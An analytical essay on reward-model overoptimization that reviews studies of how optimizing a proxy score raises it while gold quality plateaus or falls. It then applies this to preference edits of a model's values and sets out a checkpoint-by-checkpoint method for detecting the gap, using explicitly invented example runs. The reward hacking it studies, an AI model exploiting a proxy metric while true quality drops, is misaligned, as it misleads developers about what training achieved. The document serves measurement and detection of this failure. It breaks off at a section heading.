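In an invented example, a response at proxy rank $u$, scaled from 0 to 1, has gold quality $g(u) = u - u^{20}$. Gold quality improves with proxy rank up to about the 85th percentile and then collapses, because the top of the ranking is full of responses that exploit the proxy's mistakes. If we sample $n$ responses and keep the one the proxy ranks highest, its expected gold score is $n/(n+1) - n/(n+20)$. This is 0.45 for a single sample, 0.63 for n = 4, 0.45 again for n = 20, and 0.16 for n = 100. The average proxy rank of the winner, $n/(n+1)$, rises the whole time.

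Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the gold score. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold score plus a constant. It gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so stronger selection never lowers the gold score.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the gold curve under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Its theorem says the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold score, which is too general. Suppose the gold score is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected gold score is then 0.40 for one sample, 0.60 for four, 0.05 for fifty and almost 1 for ten thousand, so the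 curve turns twice. The theorem does hold if the gold score, as a function of proxy rank, turns at most once. This is plausible for many proxies, but a team that sees its gold score fall can't be certain that it would keep falling as n increases.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies did better. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and each proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of $a$ for every proxy, and only $b$ fell as proxy size increased. In the example above, halving $b$ to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and the peak's height.

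Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change it. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if they differed in size and amount of training data, but their evidence was weak.

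Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Later experiments with other training methods found larger differences between policy sizes.

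### The KL penalty and the trouble with KL

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the policy away from responses on which the proxy is unreliable. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of this penalty. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score only as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other runs.

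Fresh labels might do what the penalty could not. Suppose that a team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new proxy on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The extra term $b\,d\log k$ is the benefit of relabelling. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their law but did not test it. The result can't hold for very large $k$, because the law fails at short distances.

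Gao and colleagues' results also show that KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. It grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in unpenalized reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to reach the peak gold score and to fall from it. This is because KL divergence counts every change to the output, including drift that affects neither score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can affect both. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher gold peak.

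### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now train the policy on preference pairs directly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three such methods, called DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three work on the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right],$$

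where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model before training. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, and this loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows. IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$ and so aims for a margin of exactly 1. SLiC stops pushing once the margin has reached 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original.

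Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. Their gold score was the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. GPT-4 had not labelled the training data, so it is more independent than the gold model of Gao and colleagues, but it is also a less certain standard of quality.

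For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The fall often came early, and the runs with the loosest constraint tended to do best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training. The researchers also report this pattern for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, and a different dataset. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so a small dip in one run is weak evidence of a decline, and the repetition across methods, model sizes and settings is more convincing.

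The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall in win rate, but they aren't enough to distinguish between the two laws.

The largest model trained with IPO is an exception, with little or no overoptimization. IPO also generally kept the divergence lower, and Rafailov and colleagues note that other work has found training with a fixed margin more stable. The smallest model got worse almost immediately under all three methods, whereas policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that direct alignment uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller proxy.

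These experiments plot only the gold curve, because direct alignment has no separate proxy score. The closest substitute is how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the human comparisons correctly. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the win rate.

Gold reward falls even though training involves no search for new responses that fool a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in one comparison and loses to it in another. The DPO loss is lowest whenever both probabilities have changed by the same factor from their original values. This is true if each response keeps half the probability, but also if nearly all of it goes to a third response that appears in no comparison. In a small simulation, all three methods moved a good deal of probability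 to sequences outside the data.

### How much pressure the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization pressure, but Gao and colleagues gave no formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by treating optimization as choosing one response from many.

Suppose the gold scores of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Two things limit $m$. A policy that may diverge by only $K$ nats can choose among roughly $e^K$ candidates, however good its information. And $M$ comparisons tell it something about at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ are suitable answers to the prompt at hand. Apart from small constants, the gain can't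 exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and $pM = 1{,}000$, the logarithm is 6.9 and the ceiling is 3.7. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 15%, to 4.3.

The formula also suggests setting the divergence budget $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure, so the rule is more useful for adjusting $K$ as the data grows than for choosing its initial value. A team that collects ten times as many comparisons can raise $K$ by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples.

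The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 or more comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, using best-of-n and a second method that weights each response according to its proxy score.

The best gold gain a proxy achieved grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This form explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variance with error-free labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% when noise had reversed about a third of them. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, but plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The two logarithmic forms were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, while the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were error-free.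 Each fit covers ten proxies and has two free parameters, so any curve that flattens in roughly the right way can easily explain a high percentage of the variance. The fits also describe the height of the peak, and do not test whether it comes at the divergence that the rule recommends.

In the formula, gold reward levels off and never falls, which seems to contradict the earlier curves. The difference arises because the theory assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons. The errors of such a proxy cancel out on average, so further optimization stops raising gold reward but does not lower it. A trained network's errors are not guaranteed to cancel, so optimizing against it can lower gold reward.

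The experiments don't settle whether the gold score fell or levelled off after its peak. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues kept only the highest gold gain over all values of n up to 8,192, which discards what came after the peak. They plot whole curves for four amounts of data but don't discuss what those curves do after the peak. Developers can use the result to estimate how much gold gain a given dataset can yield, but not how much they would lose by optimizing past the peak.

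### Runs in which the gold score kept rising

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the most mixed evidence. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and answered "A" or "B", some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs. It labelled the stories used to train the proxies, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies then wrote pairs of new stories and were trained with DPO on a proxy's verdict on each pair. The main ratings cover about the first 460 steps.

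With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, one policy's gold rating followed the familiar curve, climbing to 803 Elo points and then dropping to 501. With a judge that had no special training, the policy peaked lower but had the higher rating at step 460, at 542. Across eight matched settings, the last rating was on average 60 points below the peak with judges that answered at once and 130 points below it with reasoning judges. The six best combinations of judge and policy all had their highest rating between steps 420 and 460. Raychev and colleagues continued some training beyond that point, but these ratings don't cover it, so they don't show whether the ratings later fell.

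A second set of runs varied $\beta$, which controls how tightly the policy is held to the original, and looser constraints helped. The highest gold rating was about 380 with the tightest constraint and 1,122 with the loosest. Over this range, following the usual advice to hold the policy close to the original would have greatly lowered the gold rating. This result is compatible with the earlier laws, which also start with a rise, because all of these policies may have been short of their peak. The divergence records are too heavily processed to check whether they were.

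Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues. Larger policies trained by a reasoning judge peaked much sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and smaller ones near the end. Steps and divergence measure optimization pressure differently, so the comparison is loose, but policy size clearly mattered here. The more accurate judge also did not always produce the better policy. A reasoning judge that agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version of itself that agreed 82.3% of the time. Agreement was measured on stories written by people, and it is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge rates the stories a policy learns to write.

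The gold judge could have the same weakness. In one of the settings where its ratings favoured the judges that answered at once, 94% of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different language model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to show a clear preference. Some of the rise in gold score may therefore be specific to one judge.

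## Which parts of the reward-model result carry over to preference edits

The reward-model experiments give some reason to expect that a preference edit will stop improving the preference it targets while its A/B score keeps rising. That reason is stronger the more closely the two cases match, so the table pairs the parts of the experiment by Gao and colleagues with their counterparts in a preference edit.

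| Part | Reward-model experiment | Preference edit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model that writes the responses | The edited model |
| Proxy | A learned reward model | The A/B score |
| Gold | A larger, fixed reward model | A different instrument, such as spending plans |
| Labels | The gold model's verdicts on pairs of responses | Target answers, such as the votes of simulated citizens |
| Pressure | Number of samples, training steps or KL divergence | Training steps, KL divergence or steering strength |

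The two measures in a preference edit are less closely linked than a proxy and a gold reward model, which score the same response. One measure scores the letter the model chooses in an A/B question and the other scores a spending plan, so the only link between them is that the same model produces both outputs. Training on A/B questions will improve the plans only if the letters and the plans depend on something in common inside the model.

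The source of error differs too. A reward model can overrate strange responses, and optimization tends to find them. When a question permits only two answers, there are no strange responses to find, and the A/B score correctly records which letter the model chose. The error arises when someone treats that letter as evidence of a preference.

### The argument for a plateau, and what a fall requires

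Some changes to the model raise both scores, for example a greater weight on poverty relief wherever the subject comes up. Call these shared changes. Format-specific changes raise only the A/B score, for example a habit of picking whichever option mentions poverty. The argument for a plateau then has three premises:

1. Before the edit, the A/B score tracks the preference, but imperfectly.
2. Training can raise the A/B score through shared changes and through format-specific ones.
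3. Training continues after the shared changes have run out.

If all three hold, the gold score levels off while the A/B score goes on rising. A fall in the gold score needs a further premise:

4. The later changes damage something that the gold score depends on.

A small invented model shows how much depends on the damage. Let $x$ be the optimization pressure. Shared changes add $1-e^{-x}$ to both scores, which approaches a limit of 1, and format-specific changes add $0.2x$ to the proxy. If each unit of format-specific change takes $c$ units off the gold score, the gains are

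$$P(x) = 1 - e^{-x} + 0.2x, \qquad G(x) = 1 - e^{-x} - 0.2\,c\,x.$$

With $c=0$, the gold gain rises towards 1 and stays there. With $c=0.5$, it peaks at 0.67 when $x$ is about 2.3 and falls back to zero near $x=10$, where the proxy gain has reached 3.0. The proxy curve is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the gold score is level or falling.

This model assumes shared changes come early. If format-specific habits are easier to learn, the gold score could stay flat at first and rise later, or never rise.

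### How well the A/B score tracks the preference

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates imperfectly with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. In a preference edit, the base policy is the unedited model. No single output receives both the preference score and the independent measure, so researchers have to compute the correlation over outcomes or values instead.

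The rankings collected by Mahajan and colleagues come close to this. They found that the answer options had a large effect on how well models' abstract comparisons agreed with their choices in dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the comparisons, agreement was higher for more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. With forced choices throughout, agreement had no clear relation to capability. An edit that uses forced choices on a small model may therefore start with little connection between proxy and gold.

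Mahajan and colleagues also tried to strengthen the connection by putting each model's own abstract ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models then followed their ranking slightly more closely, but many models, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. The length of the list may be part of the reason. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A prompt is also much weaker than an edit, but the result shows that making a stated ranking more prominent does not guarantee that behaviour will move towards it.

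### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Format-specific changes would be harmless if raising the proxy could never lower the gold score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi) > J_G(\pi'),$$

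where $J_P$ and $J_G$ are the expected proxy and true rewards. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy reward with an equal true reward doesn't count, so a plateau in the gold score is compatible with an unhackable proxy, but a fall is not.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic then earns more than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean a given room, but hackable if it can clean a room some of the time. For example, a robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else earns a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6. One that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time earns a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher true reward,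 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The proxy and true rewards are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions rank any policies differently, and the policies can vary freely in every direction, some small change raises one function and lowers the other. A proxy is therefore unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds among policies with nearly the highest proxy reward.

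Even a nearly perfect score on the A/B questions does not guarantee anything about the spending plans. This follows without the theorem, because the prompts are different and a model could therefore answer the questions better while writing worse plans.

But training produces only some of the possible models, and the two scores may never disagree about a finite set such as ten checkpoints. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, although a given proxy need not be one. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to the single line of models produced by steering in a fixed direction. In both cases, the only way to find out whether the two scores disagree is to measure them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable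 proxy does not always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy caused hacking in five of nine settings.

A less strict definition compares the end of optimization with the beginning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls a correlated proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the original policy. If, for example, a gold gain peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.30, the developer should have stopped earlier, but this definition would not count the outcome as hacking because the edited model is still better than the original.

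### Evidence from a value edit

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the premises in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey ratings. In the survey, the model rated how strongly statements about ten values, such as security, achievement and conformity, motivated it, on a scale from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate copy of the model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest.

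Nie and colleagues then tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict to expect from someone who cared less about that value. They measured how far each copy's verdict probabilities moved towards that verdict, compared with a control copy trained on the same prompts with unchanged ratings. The posts are a reasonable gold measure because they were not used in the edit and are very different from the survey, although the labels are subjective.

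The edit worked on new survey statements, where ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Verdicts also moved in the expected direction, by an average of 5.1 for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, on a scale where a complete reversal is 200. For five of the seven values with enough posts, the shift was reliable in all three models. Training on ratings can therefore change verdicts as well as ratings.

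Conformity was the exception, because its survey ratings fell as intended but verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in every model, by 2.4 to 3.6. Nie and colleagues tested only whether the shift was above zero, but their p-values of 0.99 or more imply that a test in the other direction would have been significant at the 1% level. The control copy and the conformity copy are therefore a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

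The wording of the statements seems to explain part of this. Most conformity statements were about rules and restraint. When GPT-4o rewrote them to describe actions, the shift in verdicts became positive in all three models. The opposite rewrite weakened the transfer of three other values, and the shift for universalism in Qwen3 8B went from 14.6 to −11.8. The same training method can apparently produce shared or format-specific changes depending on how the statements describe a value. But some rewrites may also have changed the meaning. One statement about "establishing my own goals" became a statement that clear personal goals are important, which leaves out who sets them.

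*The Value Axis* (2026) reports evidence of shared changes inside a model. It identifies a direction in the activations that distinguishes, for example, correct code from corrupted code, then uses DPO to make models prefer particular words. The preferred words moved higher along this direction, even in ordinary sentences, although the training loss didn't include the direction. The direction is also linked to confidence, so the training may have made the models surer of the expected answer without making them value the words more.

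Work on DPO provides evidence of the plateau. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found that responses kept getting longer throughout training while the win rate stopped improving after a certain point. In Rafailov and colleagues' own experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features. If so, format-specific habits may be a greater danger when editing small models.

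There is less evidence that later changes do damage. The models Nie and colleagues trained did not collapse on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so general damage probably doesn't explain the conformity result. They measured only the finished models, so the verdicts may have moved the wrong way from the start instead of peaking and then falling.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as described by Skalse and colleagues, offer a possible mechanism. Optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if improving the rewarded features takes resources from the omitted ones. A/B answers and spending plans might compete in this way for the limited changes that a small fine-tune can make, but this is speculation.

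### Targets that don't come from the gold instrument

Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on labels from the gold model, so gold reward was likely to rise at first. In the utility-control experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, none of the targets came from a gold measure. The A/B score may therefore be only weakly related to a gold measure chosen later, and the gold score could fall from the first step.

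More data may also help less in preference editing than it did for reward models. Additional comparisons gave a proxy reward model more information about the gold model's judgments. In preference editing, extra A/B questions train the model further on which letters to choose, and this improves the plans only if the questions encourage changes that affect both the choices and the plans. The gold curve is therefore more likely to fall, and it is less certain to rise first.

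### An accuracy score that stops at 100%

Reward can keep rising for as long as the policy finds responses that score higher. Accuracy on two-option questions can't go above 100%, so its curve flattens even if training continues to change the model. Suppose accuracy reaches 100% at step 600 and the gold score falls between steps 600 and 1,000. These two checkpoints are not a hackable pair when accuracy is the proxy, because accuracy hasn't risen between them. The choice margin may still be growing, however, and if it is, using it as the proxy makes this a clear case of overoptimization.

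The margin can also mislead for a different reason, which is that it compares only two answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), researchers used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten runs, even though the loss was improving. Variants such as "yes" gained probability, so the meaning of the answer did not change. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and forms of "Yes" gained probability. The margin between the trained answers can therefore grow while the model becomes more likely to give the opposite of the preferred answer.

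The ceiling makes a fall in the gold score harder to recognize as overoptimization, but it doesn't change how likely a fall is at any given step.

### KL divergence on a one-letter answer

The divergence on a one-letter answer can't exceed $-\ln p_0$, where $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to the final answer. For a model that starts undecided between "A" and "B", this limit is 0.69 nats, and the divergence is already 0.64 nats when the probability of the final answer reaches 99%.

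Divergence has no such low limit on other outputs. If an edit changes a 300-token spending plan by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence for the whole plan is 15 nats. A team that checked only A/B answers would measure almost no change, even if the plans had changed a great deal.

A KL limit doesn't directly affect the gold score. If it covers only the A/B answers, it also gives little protection against changes elsewhere, so the gold score is more likely to fall than you would expect from the small divergence. The penalty on internal changes in the utility-control experiment should reduce this risk.

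### Training towards a target and pushing without one

Fine-tuning on soft targets imitates a distribution. The derivative of the loss with respect to the choice margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-p$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p$ is the target probability, so training stops widening the margin once the model's probability matches $p$. This stopping point makes a falling gold curve less likely. Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning among the alternatives to optimizing a reward.

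The protection is incomplete. When the simulated citizens vote unanimously, training has no stopping point, although the gradient on the margin shrinks from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 0.01 at 99%. A model can also memorize the chance results of six random votes. Gao and colleagues describe such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

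Neither reward maximization nor steering has a target to stop at. Reward maximization always favors a response with a higher reward, and doubling the steering strength doubles the shift in the activations, however certain the model already is of its answer. If the shift becomes large compared with the original activations, the model's internal states are unlike any that occurred in training. A fall in the gold score is therefore more likely under strong steering than under soft-target fine-tuning.

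### What to expect from a preference edit

The prediction that carries over best is that the A/B score will overstate the gain in the preference under enough optimization pressure. This can happen without damage to the model if the score measures the preference imperfectly and training continues after it runs out of changes that raise both. Soft targets may end the training before the gap becomes large.

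A fall in the gold score is a weaker prediction. It is most plausible with strong steering, or with long training on an objective that always rewards a wider margin, and least plausible after a short fine-tune on soft targets with a penalty on other changes. Even then, the gold score may fall if the training questions and the gold instrument bring out different values, as with conformity.

The fitted laws for gold reward don't carry over. They are functions of the square root of KL divergence, which can't exceed 0.83 for an undecided A/B answer, so an edit could never reach a peak at a distance of 2.5. Measuring divergence on longer outputs would remove that limit, but the laws' coefficients would still describe reward models trained on gold labels. A team has to measure where the peak is, if there is one, for its own edit.

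## Plotting the two scores against training steps

Scores from before and after training can't show whether the gold score peaked in between. A gold score that rises ten points and then falls six ends at the same value as one that rises four and stops. The utility-control experiment has this limitation. A team has to score the model at several points during training to find a peak.

### From checkpoints to curves

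The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix both instruments before training, including the items, prompts, answer options and scoring rules, and the judge if there is one.
2. Score the unedited model with both instruments.
3. Train the model and save checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, for example after 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps.
4. Score every checkpoint with both instruments, using the same items each time.
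5. Subtract the unedited model's scores to get the gains.
6. Put the two gains on a common scale.
7. Repeat the run with several random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, and plot the average gains with intervals based on paired differences.

The trained instrument should use held-out items, because the model may have memorized the answers to its training questions. If a language model judges the gold answers, it should rate the answers from all checkpoints together at the end, in random order and without checkpoint labels. Otherwise, a change in the judge halfway through could look like a change in the edited model.

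Logarithmic intervals put most checkpoints early in training, where models often change fastest. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary instruction data and asked each checkpoint 550 open questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points and came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. This measure makes noisy scores seem to peak sooner because their margins of error are wider, but such a large shift would be early by most definitions. The study has no trained score to compare with these answers.

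In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) scored models after 16, 28, 48, 83, 144, 251, 435, 756 and 1,314 updates. Each count is about 1.7 times the previous one, so five of the nine checkpoints fall in the first 11% of the 1,314 updates.

Subtracting the unedited model's score corrects for where the model started, but not for changes that any fine-tuning would have caused. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on tasks such as classification and summarization changed models' scores on political questionnaires, and that the effect depended on the wording of the prompt. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second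 more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but were usually similar to each other. Someone who had trained only the coastal model might have attributed the whole change to the preference for coastal teams.

A control copy solves this problem. The team trains it on the same questions with the model's original answers, as Nie and colleagues did, and subtracts its score from the edited copy's score at the same step. The team can also train two copies towards opposite targets, measure each copy's gain towards its own target, and average the two gains. If fine-tuning of any kind moves the model five points towards poverty relief, that shift adds five points to one copy's gain and takes five from the other's, so the average doesn't change.

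The choice of scale is harder. Two percentages can share an axis, but a percentage and a seven-point rating first need a common scale. The team could divide each gain by the distance from the starting score to the top of the scale, or by the gain the unedited model shows when prompted to act on the preference, which is often a more realistic maximum. Neither choice changes the step at which the gold curve peaks, because dividing every gold gain by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The proxy-gold gap does depend on the scale, so its size means little unless the team chose the scale in advance.

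### An invented run

Suppose a team trains a model on A/B questions to favour poverty relief. The trained score is the model's accuracy on 400 held-out questions. For the gold score, the team gives the model 400 requests for spending plans and counts a plan as agreeing with the target preference if poverty relief gets the largest share. All the figures below are invented.

| Step | Trained accuracy | Gold agreement | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
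|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 800 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Gold agreement peaks at step 200 and then falls while trained accuracy keeps rising, so the range from 200 to 800 looks like overoptimization. The gap between the two scores doesn't reveal this, because it grows from the first checkpoint, when both scores are improving, and doesn't change distinctively at step 200. The peak is less certain than it appears in the table, since steps 100 and 200 differ by only four plans out of 400.

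The fall from 0.67 to 0.60 needs a standard error. If the two sets of 400 plans were independent samples, it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{400} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}} \approx 0.034.$$

The fall of 0.07 is then about two standard errors, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.14. That is weak evidence, and the team picked step 200 because it had the highest score, which tends to exaggerate the fall.

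But the samples aren't independent, because both checkpoints answered the same 400 requests. A request that makes almost any model favour poverty relief will probably produce agreement both times and add no noise to the difference. Suppose 54 plans changed from agreement to disagreement and 26 changed the other way. The net loss is 28 plans, or 0.07 as before, and the paired standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{54 + 26 - 28^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.022.$$

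The fall is now more than three standard errors. If the answers at the two checkpoints had been unrelated, about 186 plans would have changed instead of 80, and the paired formula would have given 0.034 again. A team should therefore save the result for every item, because it can't do this calculation from the checkpoint averages alone.

The rise in the trained score needs the same check. Between steps 400 and 800 the score rises by 0.02, which is only about one standard error if we treat the samples as independent. Between steps 200 and 800 it rises by 0.06, or about three standard errors. The claim that one score rose while the other fell is therefore much better supported over the whole range than between steps 400 and 800.

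Adding more items can't show whether another run would behave the same way. Suppose five seeds give falls of 0.09, 0.02, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.05 between steps 200 and 800. The average is 0.07, and the 95% interval, from Student's t distribution, runs from 0.03 to 0.11. With only three seeds and the same spread, it would run from −0.02 to 0.16. These intervals are paired too, because each fall compares two checkpoints of the same run. Drawing each run as a thin line behind the average also helps, because if one run peaks at step 100 and another at step 400, their average has a lower, flatter peak than either.

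### What each horizontal axis hides

Training steps are the simplest axis, and they show when the team could have stopped. But a step has no fixed size, since it could process one example or 64, and doubling the learning rate makes the model change more at each step. Many training schedules also lower the learning rate towards the end, so a curve can level off because training has slowed, even if further change was possible.

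Plotting against the number of examples seen corrects for batch size but doesn't show repetition. In one experiment by Dierking and colleagues, a training run of 1,314 examples contained only 219 different questions. Each question appeared in two answer orders, and the run went through the whole set three times. A run with 1,314 different questions would end at the same point on this axis but give the model less opportunity to memorize.

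KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, so it allows a fairer comparison between runs with different learning rates. The team should measure it on the gold prompts, since the divergence on one-letter answers soon reaches its limit. To do this, it has the edited model write answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to the gold prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and computes

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{edit}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

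The divergence does not distinguish a new tone from a new value. It also tends to grow with the length of the answers, so an edit that makes the model wordier could look like a stronger edit to its preferences. Also plotting the divergence per token helps detect this. The divergence can shrink between two checkpoints, which makes the curve double back, so the points need step labels.

The choice margin is useful after accuracy has reached its ceiling because it can keep growing, but it doesn't show the total probability of the permitted answers. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model that Dierking and colleagues used gave the letters "A" and "B" between 91% and 95% of its next-token probability. They trained it on full-sentence answers but tested it on the letters, and in three of its twelve fine-tuned copies the letters' share fell close to zero. A margin between two letters that the model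 would almost never write is weak evidence about its answers, so each checkpoint also needs a record of the letters' total probability.

Dierking and colleagues warn that their measures of pressure, which include training steps and KL penalty strength, only rank settings within a single method and don't provide a common scale across methods.

### Gold against proxy

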